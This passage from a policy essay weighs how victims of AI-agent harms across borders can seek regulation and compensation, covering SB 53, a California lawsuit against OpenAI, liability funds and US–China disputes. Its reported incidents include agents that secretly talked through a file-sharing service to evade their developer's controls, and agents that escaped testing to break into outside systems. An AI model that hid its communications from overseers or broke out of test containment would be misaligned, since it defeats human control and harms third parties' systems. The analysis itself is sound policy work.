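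Another part of SB 53 covers models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face agents, which used a file-sharing service to communicate in secret, come closer to that description, though lawyers could still argue for a long time about whether they meet it.

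On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on the older law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of the public. According to the complaint, as summarised in YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026), OpenAI privately told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The complaint also alleges that the company missed or ignored six weeks of warnings, and answered a subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents. OpenAI says that it has been open with the attorney general and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The court has not yet ruled on the claims.

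The state wants each of two defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, though a different way of counting could produce a far larger sum. The requested injunction probably matters more, because a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests properly, and OpenAI couldn't ignore a court in the city where it has its headquarters.

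That order would protect Australians too, because agents in a secure test can't reach outside servers in any country. But Bonta acts for the people of California. If OpenAI's agents had harmed only foreigners, he would have had less reason to sue and more trouble showing a nuisance to the Californian public.

### Compensation across borders

Fines go to governments, so an injured person or company usually has to bring a separate claim for compensation. Suppose a foreign developer's AI agent breaks into an Australian clinic's computers, and the clinic loses $100,000 while they are down. The clinic faces three hurdles in claiming compensation.

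The clinic could sue in Australia, where the damage happened, but might then need an American court to make the developer pay. American courts are more willing to enforce a foreign award of compensation than a foreign fine, although the developer could still object that the Australian court lacked jurisdiction. If the clinic sued in the United States, the judge might dismiss the case because Australia was a more convenient place to hear it. In 1986 a New York court dismissed claims over the Bhopal gas disaster in favor of India's courts for this reason. The disaster had killed thousands of people in India, and victims had sued the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide.

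The clinic needs the agent's logs as proof, but the developer or operator has them. A US federal court may order a company in its district to hand over evidence for use in a foreign lawsuit, though the clinic still has to know which company to name.

In an ordinary negligence claim, the clinic must show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the loss. Carelessness is difficult to prove when the industry has no settled standard for testing agents. Courts also often refuse compensation for purely financial losses.

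The clinic must clear all of these hurdles to win. If the chance is 80% that a court takes the case, 60% that the clinic proves what happened and 50% that it proves fault, its chance of winning is 24%. Its $100,000 claim is then worth $24,000 on average, which could be less than its legal costs.

Strict liability can improve those odds because the victim doesn't have to prove fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies it to software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can often claim from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative instead. But the directive protects individuals, so the clinic couldn't use it. An agent that escapes from an internal test also probably isn't a product on the market, so the directive wouldn't cover it.

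In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran wants states to go further and set up an international system of accountability and compensation. The proposal borrows principles from schemes for nuclear power, vaccines, the environment and finance. They address different hurdles:

- **Nuclear power:** Under treaties that date from the 1960s, the operator of a plant is liable for an accident whether or not it was at fault, and must carry insurance. Victims don't have to work out which supplier made the faulty part. In return, the treaties allow a limit on how much the operator pays.
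- **Vaccines:** People injured by Covid-19 vaccines from the COVAX programme in 92 poorer countries could claim from a common fund without going to court. They had to give up the right to sue if they accepted the money.
- **Finance:** Banks in the euro area pay into a common fund that helps to deal with failing banks, so the cost of one failure doesn't fall only on the country where it happens.

Compensation for oil spills is perhaps the closest environmental precedent. A shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit, and above that limit an international fund pays, using contributions from companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea. The fund can also pay when nobody knows which ship caused the spill, if the victim proves the oil came from a ship. An AI fund could similarly pay a hospital that proved an AI agent had attacked it, even if nobody knew whose agent it was. Developers could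 contribute according to their revenue or the computing power they use.

A compensation fund that developers pay into would remove the need to identify a culprit before compensating a victim, but it could still be unclear whether an AI was involved. An ordinary script can leave much the same traces as an AI agent, so the evidence may be harder to interpret than oil from a beach, which chemists can analyse. The fund might also attract claims for attacks that human hackers carried out. Developers might take less care if their contributions didn't depend on their own record, so those with more incidents should pay more.

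Open-weight models cause a further problem for a scheme based on nuclear liability. If all liability falls on the developer, few companies will publish weights, but if it falls on the operator, victims of an anonymous operator get only what a fund provides.

Tran recognises that rivalry over AI makes such cooperation difficult. The international oil fund gives some support to that worry, since the United States stayed out and created its own fund. A smaller group of states could start without the United States or China, but the companies most likely to cause claims would then contribute only if the members required it for access to their markets.

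### Can national rules be enough?

Those who think national rules can be enough point out that only a few countries host leading developers. OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal, attacked Hugging Face and took over DseWiki, so one American law on isolating tests might have prevented all three. An American regulator can inspect offices and question staff without another country's permission. A rule in one country can also help others. If Australia made OpenAI search its records for break-ins, the search could uncover victims elsewhere with little extra work.

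This argument is strong when a developer's own agents act without instructions, but much weaker when people misuse open-weight models, because the person running the model may be in a country that has no AI law or can't enforce one. Tran also emphasises that countries differ in their ability to oversee AI. A treaty could help pay for expert investigators, but it wouldn't create them. For open-weight models, cooperation between police forces may do more good than a global regulator.

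The argument also assumes that the home country wants to regulate its companies, and that its rules will protect foreigners. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge US states' AI laws in court. He has said that he wants to leave the technology where it is. Even a willing government can set thresholds that leave out most of the harm its companies have done abroad, as California did in SB 53.

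Other countries that try to fill the gap may face pressure from Washington. TimesLIVE reports that the US government called Australia's online safety plans "censorship", and that the Trump administration was already angry about Australia's social media ban for under-16s. Johanna Weaver, formerly Australia's chief cyber negotiator at the UN, thinks Australia could lead a campaign for better AI safeguards because it has regulated despite American resistance, but that much depends on how the United States responds. Washington would find it harder to punish one country if several adopted the same reporting rule together.

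A home state can also undermine foreign rules by restricting access. Information Age's *Call to action* describes a US directive in 2026 that withdrew Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 from everyone who wasn't American, on national security grounds. A foreign regulator can't test a model it isn't allowed to use, and a threat to ban the model from its market has no force if the model has already been withdrawn. But the developer can still use the model at home to run an agent that breaks into a server in Sydney.

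The governments with the most power over AI developers disagree about how to govern AI internationally. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI, and in 2026 he again warned against global governance. In late 2026, the United States relied on voluntary commitments from companies and the incident channel to China. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and Xi called for more coordination on AI safety when he met Trump in November 2026. But China did not offer to accept binding limits either. Its proposal would give other countries more say, but not necessarily access to a Chinese company's logs.

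The companies have been more open to outside rules than the US government. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, warned the UN Security Council about the risks of AI on 23 September 2026, and the following month their companies supported a reporting duty in Australia. They may well be sincere, but they would also benefit from a single set of rules that applied to their competitors. Their public statements also don't give Australia any power to check what they report.

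Without settling the dispute over global governance, home states could agree to make their developers notify foreign victims directly, keep the relevant logs, and answer questions from the victim's government. OpenAI would remain under American law and DeepSeek under Chinese law. Such an agreement would have helped Australia far more than an international regulator with no access to OpenAI's records, but it would do little for someone harmed through an open-weight model by a user nobody can find.
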